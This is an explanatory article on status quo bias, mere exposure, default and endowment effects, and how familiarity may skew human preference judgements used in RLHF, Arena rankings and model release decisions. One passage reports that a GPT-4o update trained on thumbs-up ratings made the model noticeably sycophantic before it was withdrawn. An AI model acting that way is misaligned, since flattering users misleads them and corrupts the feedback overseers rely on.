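# Status quo bias in human preference data and its effect on comparisons of AI models

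## What is status quo bias, and how are AI models compared by human preference?

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one, beyond what its merits and the costs of switching justify. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s in choices about investments, insurance and jobs. It matters for artificial intelligence because much of the field relies on people judging which of two answers is better. Companies use these judgements to train chat assistants, public websites use them to rank models, and product teams consult them before releasing or retiring a model. If the people judging favour the assistant they already know, that bias can affect training, rankings and product decisions.

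*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models with human judgements, gives two possible replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow and asks for help. The blunt reply recommends practising the slides a few times, getting some sleep and not overthinking it. The warm reply begins with sympathy, then suggests practising once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting. Suppose the advice is equally good, and a judge who works with a warm assistant every day picks the warm reply. The judge may have a sound reason, since warmth may really help a panicking person. But the judge may also pick it just because it sounds like the assistant they are used to, in which case a colleague with a terse assistant would have picked the blunt reply for an equally poor reason. The dataset records the same preference for the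 warm reply whichever reason the judge had. The choice here depends on the model's persona, meaning its recognisable tone, warmth, formatting and habits of phrase.

### Status quo bias and its neighbours

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* and introduced a way to detect it. They wrote several versions of each decision problem and gave each economics student only one. In the neutral version of an investment problem, the student imagines inheriting a large sum of money and chooses among a moderate-risk stock, a high-risk stock, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In a status quo version, the student has the same four choices but inherits a portfolio with a significant portion already invested in the moderate-risk stock, and the taxes and commissions on any change are negligible. If more students choose the moderate-risk stock in this version,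 the increase must be due to its being the status quo. Across the problems, students chose an option more often when it was the status quo. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser use "status quo bias" broadly, to include people who stick with their current option for good reasons, such as the expense of changing. The stricter sense, which excludes these cases, is more useful for AI because a judge with good reasons for sticking with an option does not need correcting.

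Status quo bias is easy to confuse with other effects that favour what people know, such as the mere exposure effect, in which repeated contact alone makes people like something more. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, set out the hypothesis and cited an experiment in which people rated a nonsense word as better after using it repeatedly. Such an experiment involves no status quo, because participants have no current word to keep or abandon.

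Repetition can also make something less appealing, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Headlines win elections*, a 2023 paper on exposure to invented news media, reviews earlier work in which liking rose reliably with about ten presentations, but the effect reversed for certain kinds of stimuli, especially at thirty or more. Someone who uses an assistant daily sees its stock phrases far more than thirty times, so familiarity with a model may not always raise its ratings.

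The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. They attribute both this effect and status quo bias to loss aversion, the greater weight people give to losses than to equal gains. Loss aversion cannot fully explain status quo bias, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in problems with no explicit gains or losses, such as choosing the colour of a new car.

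The default effect is a pull towards whichever option applies if a person does nothing. Kahneman and colleagues report a study of car insurance in which the default was either a cheaper policy that restricted the right to sue or a policy that included the full right. When the cheaper policy was the default, 23 percent of people bought the full right. When the full right was included by default, 53 percent kept it. A default need not be a person's status quo. For example, someone new to a chat application has no current model, but the application preselects one, and they may reasonably take that as advice.

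Switching costs are the real time, effort or risk of moving. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, find them wherever a customer buys a product repeatedly and would lose something by changing seller. A firm whose staff have spent months fitting their prompts to one model has something to lose by moving. If that loss exceeds the gain from a better model, staying is not bias. Uncertainty can also justify staying. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a buyer choosing between two brands that look alike at first. If the brand tried first proves reliable, the buyer has reason to keep it, even though the other might have served just as well.

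One vote is seldom enough to tell which of these causes is at work, so we use the neutral term "familiarity effect" for any change in a judgement caused by earlier exposure to a model, name or style, whether or not the change is an error.

### Who judges the models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people would probably prefer. Lambert breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and they train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters in this last step,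 so a habit it has learned from them continues to affect training.

The raters are largely paid workers. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, often through specialist vendors, and a smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. The answers tend to come from the family of models being trained, because such data works better, so raters are often comparing closely related models. Raters generally see no model names, though someone who spends weeks on one contract may well learn to recognize the models' style. They have no incumbent in the task itself (an incumbent is the model or persona a person already uses, or the one a company currently serves), because they neither keep nor lose a model by rating it. They do bring habits from whatever assistant they use outside work, but there is little information about this, and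 Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. Lambert warns that strong openings, flattery, length and formatting can bias raters, but does not list familiarity with a model.

Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models using votes from volunteers. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and excludes from its rankings any vote cast after the names appear, according to Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors. The site tells visitors that their votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, but such influence would be a good reason to scrutinize the votes.

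Arena uses blind comparisons, so judges aren't told which model wrote which answer, but they can still see each model's persona in its writing. A person who reads one assistant every day may recognise its headings and closing offers of help, or may be more comfortable with them without recognising them. As with paid raters, each voter's status quo is the assistant they already use elsewhere, because the task itself doesn't include one.

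Companies also collect feedback from their own users before and after a release. Lambert shows a screen on which ChatGPT asked a user to choose between answers from two test versions. The answers were so similar in content that the choice could hardly provide much information. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect simpler feedback. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, lists the checks that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs before an update: benchmark tests, safety evaluations, trials by in-house experts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small set of real users and track their engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

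Developers can feed these signals back into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The company began to withdraw the update three days after rolling it out. OpenAI explains, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Interconnects adds that in-house testers sensed something was wrong while the other scores looked strong. So users do not reject every change to a model they already use, at least in the short run.

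In product tests, unlike in the other two settings, the judges have a status quo. Users know which product they have open, even if nobody tells them which version is answering, and they have used the current model for weeks or months. In-house testers know which model is the candidate.

### From votes to scores

Reward models and arena rankings commonly rest on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each item a score, r, and gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

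P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The items being compared are whole models on Arena and single answers to a given prompt in a reward model. If two items have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4, and A is predicted to win 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) of the time, or about 60 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

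In practice, the software starts with the votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. Developers train a reward model by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over all the comparisons, so each human choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

As Lambert explains, this assumes that every item has a latent strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. The basic formula has no term for the judge, so it treats judges as interchangeable and any differences between them as noise that favours neither side. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but every judge has a habit that favours A's manner by 0.4 on the score scale. A then wins 60 percent of the votes and scores 0.4 higher than B, exactly as if it were the better model. Collecting more votes makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the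 error.

The formula can be extended to correct for bias. Arena controls for style by adding terms for further features, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces open-source code with an extension of this kind. A term for the assistant a judge uses daily would be no harder to write, but someone would first have to ask the judge which assistant that is.

### Three routes for familiarity

Familiarity could tilt comparisons of AI models in three ways. First, in a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model wrote which answer, but one answer may be in a style the judge is used to. Mere exposure could lead the judge to favor that answer, and habituation could do the reverse, but reluctance to part with something could not have either effect because the judge is not giving anything up. This is the route that could affect paid raters and arena voters. Second, in an open comparison, such as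 an office trial of two labeled assistants, the judge may recognize a model's name. Brand loyalty can then affect the choice, as can trust that the model has earned. Third, people may lose a model they already use, as when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and many of its users objected. The endowment effect, switching costs and attachment can all affect their preference, and they are deciding whether to give something up rather than which of two answers is better.

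What people usually buy can differ from what they prefer in a blind test. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recount that in 1980 the brewer Schlitz served its own beer and Budweiser, in unmarked containers, to 100 people who had each signed an affidavit that they drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. On live television, between 45 and 55 percent of such drinkers said they preferred the Schlitz. Whatever kept these people buying Budweiser had no apparent effect on their choices when the beers were unlabeled.

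Coca-Cola's change of recipe is a similar example. In blind tests, consumers, including loyal Coke drinkers, preferred a new, sweeter recipe by a large margin, so the company replaced the old one with it. By the time Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote, the original had returned as Coke Classic and was outselling the new version three to one. They interpreted this as loyalty to the status quo outweighing taste. The example is less clear than the beer, because the company had also taken away the drink customers were used to, and sales figures can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the label.

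Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment that separates liking a thing from being unwilling to part with it. Half of a class of 63 students received pens, and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. Everyone then ranked the attractiveness of six possible gifts, and after that chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, compared with only 24 percent of the others. Yet the owners had not rated pens as any more attractive. Extending this result to AI models is an inference, though a natural one. Users might strongly resist losing a model and still, when reading its answers without a label, rate them no higher than anyone else would. So if a blind vote found no preference for the incumbent, the company would still have little idea how its users will react when it switches that model off.

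## How strong is status quo bias in ordinary choices?

The usual starting point is the questionnaire that Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. They compared how often students chose an option when it was the status quo, when another option was, and when none was. In a two-stock version of the inheritance problem, the moderate-risk stock was chosen by 60 percent of students when neither stock was the status quo, 63 percent of those who imagined inheriting that stock, and 44 percent of those who imagined inheriting the high-risk one. Some shifts were much larger. In a problem about choosing a new car in one of four colours, 22 percent chose red when no colour was the status quo, 53 percent when red was, and 15 percent when another colour was.

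Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all these problems and fitted two lines:

share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that half of people would choose in a neutral setting is therefore chosen by about 59 percent when it is the status quo, and by about 41 percent when its rival is. If four options are equally popular, making one of them the status quo raises its share from 25 to about 38 percent. The gain shrinks as an option becomes more popular, so one that 80 percent of people would choose anyway gains only about three points. The results would be the same if 17 percent of people always took the status quo and everyone else chose as they would in a neutral setting, though the lines can't show whether people really divide up that way.

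Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59–41 split between two equally good models would produce a score gap of about 0.36. That would seriously distort a ranking of AI models, but the figure comes from students answering a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. The students earned nothing for their answers. Many of the groups had only about 20 people, and the difference between an option's share as the status quo and its share as an alternative was significant at the lenient 10 percent level in only 31 of 54 cases. The status quo was always listed first, whereas the order of options in the neutral version varied, so some of the effect could have been a preference for whatever came first.

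Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, dealt with the last of these problems by randomising the order of the options. They ran two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants recruited online. They used four-option versions of the original problems and checked that participants understood the scenario and knew what the status quo was before choosing.

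The bias appeared again in choices about a road-safety budget, an inherited portfolio and a college job. It was strongest for the budget, where the odds of choosing any given allocation were at least 2.4 times as high when it was current policy as when another allocation was. A 2.4-fold increase in odds would raise an option's share of choices from 20 percent to nearly 38 percent. Neither experiment found a consistent effect for car colour, which had produced some of the most striking results in the original study. In the second experiment, people chose silver less often when it was the status quo than when another colour was.

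Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the exception, none of which they could test. Most people know which colours they like. Changing the order only requires telling the dealer, the result is certain, and it was the dealer who picked the status quo colour. With a public budget, people are less sure what they want, can imagine many downsides to changing it, and may assume that others have already examined the current split and accepted it.

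The contrast between colours and budgets is useful for thinking about how people judge AI replies, although it is only an analogy. A reader can decide at a glance whether a reply is too chatty, much as they can decide whether they like a colour. It is harder to judge whether the reply's tax advice is correct, and a reader who can't tell has more reason to choose what is familiar.

The replication's samples were somewhat smaller than the 355 people a later calculation called for. More importantly, the participants had no real previous choice to stick to, since the status quo existed only in the wording.

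Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested problems in which people set an amount, which Xiao and colleagues did not repeat. In one, students acting as a water commissioner during a drought gave a town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous figure was 300,000. So about a quarter of the difference in starting points remained in their allocations. In another problem, students ran a consulting firm that might move offices, with the new landlord covering the moving expenses. To move from a newer, better-located building to an older one, they wanted a rent cut averaging 22.4 percent. To move from the older building to the newer one, they would accept a rent difference equivalent to only 10.1 percent.

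The evidence was weaker when students created their own status quo. They leased aircraft for an imaginary airline in two successive years, with a good economic forecast for one year and a bad one for the other, and could change the fleet at no charge. In the version that Samuelson and Zeckhauser designed to be cleanest, 87 percent chose a large fleet under the good forecast when it came first, compared with 66 percent when it came second. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect, and in one of those the differences were opposite to what status quo bias predicts. Most people who use an AI assistant picked it themselves, so this weaker evidence is closer to their situation than the evidence from the inherited portfolio.

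### Health plans and pensions

People who keep the same option year after year may still prefer it, so keeping it is not in itself evidence of bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared long-standing members of a scheme with newcomers, who had no status quo and could serve as a control group.

Only about 3 percent of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a given year. Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan in 1980, and several competing plans became available over the next few years. By the middle of the decade, 12.4 percent of new enrollees aged 32 to 41 were choosing Blue Cross, compared with 33.0 percent of people the same age who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 24.7 and 50.0 percent. Established members would have had to switch plans about ten times as often as they did for their choices to come close to those of new enrollees.

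Some of this large gap may be sensible. A long-standing member may have a doctor they would lose by changing plans, while a newcomer often has no such tie. The response to a new Blue Cross plan supports this reading. The plan was cheaper and kept the free choice of doctor, and 466 members switched to it in its first year, about 5 percent of everyone enrolled in any plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found little or no bias in moves between the two Blue Cross plans. They attributed this partly to the new plan's familiarity and partly to the difficulty of studying several unfamiliar competitors. If AI users behave similarly, they may accept a new version of their assistant fairly easily as long as it keeps what they rely on.

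The pension data are less persuasive. Members of TIAA-CREF, a retirement scheme for teachers and academics, could change once a year, for free, how they divided future contributions between a fund of bonds and loans and a fund of stocks. Only 28 percent had ever done so. Yet new members chose much the same division as existing ones. Among people in their forties, 50 percent of new members and 49 percent of existing members split the money equally. These figures show plenty of inertia but little sign that it kept people from what they would choose afresh. As Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the comparison can reveal a bias only if new members' choices have shifted over time, and the overall pattern of contributions had barely moved in six years.

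### Selling a mug

The experiments on ownership used real goods and real money. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a mug to every other student in a class of 44 and then opened a market for the mugs. If owning a mug does not affect how much a person values it, the students who value mugs most are as likely to be without one as with one, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should be sold. The four rounds of trading produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 sales. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

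General reluctance to trade can't explain this result, because the same students had first traded tokens redeemable for cash about as often as theory predicted. Over four such experiments, trade in tokens reached 91 percent of the predicted volume, compared with 31 percent for mugs, pens and cardboard binoculars. The gap between owners and buyers did not close as the students gained experience.

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, proposed a different cause: participants misunderstand the unusual procedures that experimenters use to get them to name a price. The gap for mugs vanished when the procedures included enough safeguards against such misunderstandings. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment on the paper, confirmed this result for mugs but found that the gap persisted for lotteries under the same procedures, as it had in data that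 Plott and Zeiler had collected and left out of their paper. In a 2011 reply, Plott and Zeiler maintained that experimenters can turn the gap for ordinary goods on and off by changing the procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings.

Researchers disagree more about what causes the gap than about whether it appears in ordinary experiments. The gap depends so much on the goods and the instructions that it can't be used to estimate how much more people value an AI model because they already have it.

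### Defaults

There is far more evidence on defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out arrangement, in which people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in one. On average, making something the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the increase was 27 percentage points. The closest equivalent from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's fitted lines is 17 points, calculated as an option's share when it is the status quo minus its share when it is the alternative.

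Individual results varied widely around that average. Forty-six were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and in two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to what a default will do in a new setting. Selective publication doesn't seem to have inflated the average. When Jachimowicz and colleagues adjusted for studies that appeared to be missing from the literature, the estimate rose to 0.80.

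Some of the variation is related to the type of choice, as defaults had larger effects in consumer choices than elsewhere and smaller effects in environmental choices. Two coders also rated how much each default worked as a recommendation, as a status quo, or as the option that took less effort. Defaults had more influence when they resembled a recommendation or a status quo, but effort made no detectable difference. However, the ratings were rough, and few studies deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out.

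The influence of defaults also seems to depend on how long people take to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence on quick decisions. When decisions took longer, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. A judge who reads two AI answers slowly may therefore be less open to this influence than one who hurries through a batch.

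### Repeated exposure

Research on mere exposure is the closest match to a blind comparison in which one answer is in a familiar style. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) covers 268 curves of liking against repetition from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose with repetition and later fell, forming an upside-down U.

The rise and fall appeared for visual material but not for sounds, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Reading a chat assistant's answers is visual and often takes more than a minute, so there is some reason to expect a similar curve. But it is unclear from the curve when the decline would begin for something as varied as written replies.

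How often an item appears may matter less than how often the items around it appear. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue that people come to like frequent things partly because those things stand out from rarer ones. In one of their experiments, people saw some items nine times and liked them more when the other items had appeared less often than that, rather than more often. The absolute number of showings had no significant effect. To support their argument, they cite Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, which found a moderate exposure effect when a presentation mixed many stimuli and no significant effect when each presentation contained only one. Montoya and colleagues, however, found that liking rose and then fell with repetition in both arrangements.

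If Mrkva and Van Boven are right, people who use only one assistant should come to like its manner more than people who rotate among three, even if both groups read the same number of its answers. This prediction comes from work on much simpler material, and testing it would take an experiment with chatbots.

### Why people stay, and what happens when nobody owns anything

Psychologists and economists have proposed many causes of status quo bias, and more than one may affect a given decision. Most of these would give the familiar model little or no advantage in a blind comparison of two AI answers, where the judge owns neither answer and has to read both.

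Loss aversion should have little effect on judges who aren't giving anything up. It could still matter if they compare both answers with the assistant they use at home and experience a missing summary or a cooler tone as a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention an experiment in which arbitrarily labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive, so status quo bias may not require ownership. In a blind comparison, however, neither answer is labelled as the status quo.

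Regret is another possible explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, following Kahneman and Tversky, suggest that people regret a bad outcome more after making a change than after doing nothing. Regret should not favour either answer when a judge compares two, because choosing either takes the same click and the judge seldom finds out what would have followed from either. It is also doubtful as a general explanation of the bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought regret could play a part in the portfolio and job problems but not in the safety budget problem, yet the safety budget problem produced the strongest effect when Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment.

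David Gal attributes the mug results to inertia, according to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*. He argues that few people have an exact value in mind for a mug, so there is a range of prices at which neither an owner nor a buyer has much incentive to trade. For AI comparisons, this suggests that judges without a clear preference will avoid deciding if they can. Arena voters can declare a tie or leave, so inertia might produce more ties and abandoned votes, but it gives no reason to expect the familiar answer to win.

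According to query theory, people work out what they want by considering one option at a time, and they find more reasons for the option they consider first, which is normally the current one. A reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which assesses research plans before the data exist, describes a supporting experiment by Dinner and colleagues in which participants who had to think first about the merits of the non-default option showed no significant default effect. In 2023 the service accepted a plan to replicate the work. In a pairwise comparison, the screen layout largely determines which answer people read first, so query theory predicts an advantage for the answer in that position. A site that places the models at random would spread this advantage evenly between them.

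Limited attention may be the simplest explanation for status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that understanding even one health plan takes a long time, so an employee who already understands their own may compare it with only a few others. Requiring a judge to read both answers removes most of the familiar option's advantage, but some could remain if the judge skims, because a familiar layout is probably easier to skim.

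Mere exposure could still affect a blind comparison. Practice could too, because people who have learned where an assistant puts its conclusions may get more out of an answer arranged that way. If a blind test did find that people favour their usual assistant's style, exposure or practice would therefore be a more likely cause than loss aversion.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The classic findings apply better to some judgements of AI than to others. The table shows which of the conditions that seem to strengthen the bias are present for a paid rater, an arena voter and a daily user deciding whether to change assistants. The entries are inferences from how each task works.

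| Condition | Paid rater | Arena voter | Daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named incumbent | Usually absent, as answers carry no model names | Absent until after the vote | Present |
| Inaction keeps the current option | Absent | Absent, as a tie or an abandoned vote keeps nothing | Present |
| Many alternatives | Usually absent, with two answers to compare | Absent, with two answers to compare | Present, with many rival products and sometimes several models in one menu |
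| Uncertainty about quality | Present when the rater cannot check an answer | Present when the voter cannot check an answer | Present, as the user can't know how an untried model will perform over months |

The effect of a label is well supported, because the versions of the questionnaire differed only in a few words naming the status quo. The role of inaction is harder to isolate. Students had to tick a box whether they kept the status quo or changed it, so the bias can occur without inaction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser still expected it to be stronger where people can keep the status quo by doing nothing.

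The claim that status quo bias grows with the number of alternatives rests largely on arithmetic from the original study. The fitted lines were the same for two, three and four options, but each option's neutral share is smaller when there are more of them, and less popular options gain more from being the status quo. Xiao and colleagues used only four-option problems, so they did not test this claim. The claim that uncertainty affects the bias rests partly on their untested explanation of why the results for budgets and colours differed.

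*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, an experimental paper, suggests that dissimilarity between options may be an important source of the bias. If so, the bias may be weaker among paid raters, who often compare answers from closely related models, than among arena voters, who are more likely to see two models with very different styles.

Uncertainty is the main condition that still applies to paid raters and arena voters, and the 59–41 split from the questionnaire is a poor estimate of what their votes would show. Judges might recognise a model by its style when its name is hidden, but we can't tell from the older experiments how often they do. Asking judges about their own bias may not help much. In discussions after the questionnaire, most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students readily accepted that the group had shown a bias, but they seemed slightly sceptical that they would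 fall for it themselves.

All four conditions apply to the daily user, along with some that the questionnaire left out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that in real life people may have lived with their choice for a long time, may have told others about it, and may never notice that they have a decision to make. The daily user also faces real switching costs, which the questionnaire ruled out or made negligible. The Harvard health plans are therefore a closer guide to this user than the inherited portfolio is. But it is hard to tell why people stay in either case, since an employee who stayed with Blue Cross may have been ignoring a better plan or may have wanted to keep a good doctor.

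## When is preferring the familiar a mistake?

A person may keep using a familiar model when a newer one is available because the old model suits them better, because switching would take more effort than it saves, or because they know the old model's faults and not the new one's. These can be good reasons even when the new model is better for most people. The person shows status quo bias only if they favour the old model simply because it is the one they have.

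People may not know why they prefer the familiar model. For example, a lawyer who complains that the new model writes worse summaries could be right, or the summaries could seem worse because the layout is different. One test is to ask which model the lawyer would pick if they had never used either, needed the same time to learn each, and had a list of each one's typical errors. If they would pick the new one, the old one doesn't suit them better, and they must be staying with it because of the effort of switching, the new model's unknown faults, or bias.

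### When switching pays

Effort is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose a new model saves two minutes on each task, but learning to use it well takes three hours. The gain from switching, in minutes, is

gain = 2 × number of tasks − 180

so switching pays after 90 tasks. Someone who expects to do only 40 tasks before the next update would save 80 minutes and spend 180, and is right to stay. Someone who expects to do 300 would come out seven hours ahead.

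This assumes that people will have to start learning again after the next update. If most of what they learn carries over, they should also count the tasks they will do on later versions.

Skipping an update can be sensible even when skipping every update is a mistake. Suppose a new version appears every 40 tasks, each version makes a task two minutes faster than the last did, and catching up takes three hours however many versions were skipped. Over six updates, a person who switches every time spends 1,080 minutes relearning. A person who switches every second time loses 780 minutes, 540 to relearning and 240 to slower work in between. A person who never switches loses 1,680 minutes to slower work. So one skipped update is poor evidence of bias, but a long run of them is better evidence.

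A newcomer who has to spend three hours learning either model should take the new one from the start. The newcomer and the established user can therefore make opposite choices without either being wrong. This is one reason the difference between new and existing members' choices of Harvard health plans didn't prove a bias.

The estimates can still be biased. Someone who guesses that relearning will take six hours, when it will take three, puts the break-even point at 180 tasks and may stay with the old model too long. In *The Reversal Test*, a philosophy paper about human enhancement, Bostrom and Ord (2006) warn that the burdens of a transition are easy to overstate, since people bear them once and the benefits continue. Hours already spent learning the old model should not count, because they are gone whichever model the person uses next.

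### A better model with unfamiliar faults

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can make users' decisions worse, because the users have learned when to trust the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

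Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game with online workers. An AI named Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The worker could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin started out 80 percent accurate, so accepting every label would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin mislabelled, such as blue squares.

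Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and they did better than they would have without it. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers had to learn its faults again before their performance settled, and they did worse than if its accuracy had stayed at 80 percent.

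The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knew Marvin's faults perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Wrongly accepting a single label costs 16 cents, so a small rise in accuracy isn't worth much to a worker who no longer knows where the errors are.

Updates that improve a model overall but introduce new errors may be common. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40, where the new classifier failed on 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right.

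Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's successes. In these experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a high degree of compatibility reduced accuracy more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the training objective to individual users and improved this trade-off by around 20 percent on average, and by up to 300 percent for some users. An update can evidently disrupt some users and not others, so a company can't tell from average accuracy alone whether a particular user is right to object.

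It is unclear how far this applies to chat assistants. The workers in the experiment found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. People who ask an assistant for advice often never find out, so they may know less about its faults than they think. The experiment also measured how well people worked with each version, not which version they wanted, so we can't use it to estimate how many people resist updates for this reason.

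### Telling habit from taste

All four reasons look the same to an outsider, because in each case the person keeps choosing the same model. Economists have long studied part of this problem: whether choosing something makes a person more likely to choose it again, or whether people just have different, lasting tastes. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true state dependence". The dependence is spurious if lasting differences between people only make it seem that past choices have an effect.

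Heckman uses urns of red and black balls to explain the difference between spurious and true dependence. In our case, drawing a red ball stands for using a warm assistant on a given day. Dependence is spurious if people have different mixtures in their urns and put each ball back after drawing it. Those with many red balls will tend to keep drawing red, although no draw affects the next. Dependence is true if everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn.

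Spurious dependence can look strong. Suppose half of a group uses the warm assistant on 80 percent of days, the other half uses it on 20 percent, and nobody's choice on one day affects the next. Across the whole group, people who used the warm assistant yesterday have a 68 percent chance of using it today, compared with 32 percent for everyone else. Someone who didn't know about the two halves could easily conclude that using the assistant had created a habit.

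Researchers can separate the effect of past choices from lasting differences in people's preferences by following the same people over time and allowing for those differences. Heckman did this in a study of married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked recently made them more likely to work now, even after he allowed for lasting differences. He found no good evidence of this effect among younger women. Estimates that ignored lasting differences greatly overstated the influence of past work.

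The method assumes that unmeasured differences between people affect their past choices but do not result from them. Heckman could not test this assumption, and it could easily fail with AI assistants. If using a warm assistant for months makes someone want warmth, an economist using this method might treat the acquired taste as one the person always had.

*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) found a similar result for supermarket brands, with better data on repeated choices. Shoppers were more likely to buy a brand they had bought before, even after the analysis allowed flexibly for differences in taste. Temporary shifts in taste that last for several shopping trips could not explain the result either. The possible causes the paper considers include loyalty created by past purchases and the effort of searching for alternatives.

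The main assumption here is that the statistical model adequately describes shoppers' tastes and where each shopper started. The starting point is hard to describe because the records usually begin partway through a person's shopping history. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) offers a correction that assumes prices and choices had already settled into an equilibrium. Simonov and colleagues found that, without a proper correction, the estimated effect of past purchases can be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. An equilibrium is plausible for mature packaged goods but much less plausible for chat assistants, whose makers keep changing both the products and the prices.

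The economist Benjamin Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 employees who joined the same firm a year apart (summarised in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, 2014). The newer group joined just as the premium for comprehensive health insurance rose. The earlier group had almost identical demographics, but many of its members already had the comprehensive plan as their default. The newer employees were much less likely to choose that plan. Handel then built a model that accounted for health risk and attitudes to risk, and estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

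The comparison works only if the two groups had similar tastes before they joined. The dollar figure also requires the model to capture what each plan was worth to each person. If the model leaves out a good reason for staying, such as the hours it takes to compare plans, the estimate of inertia will include the value of that reason.

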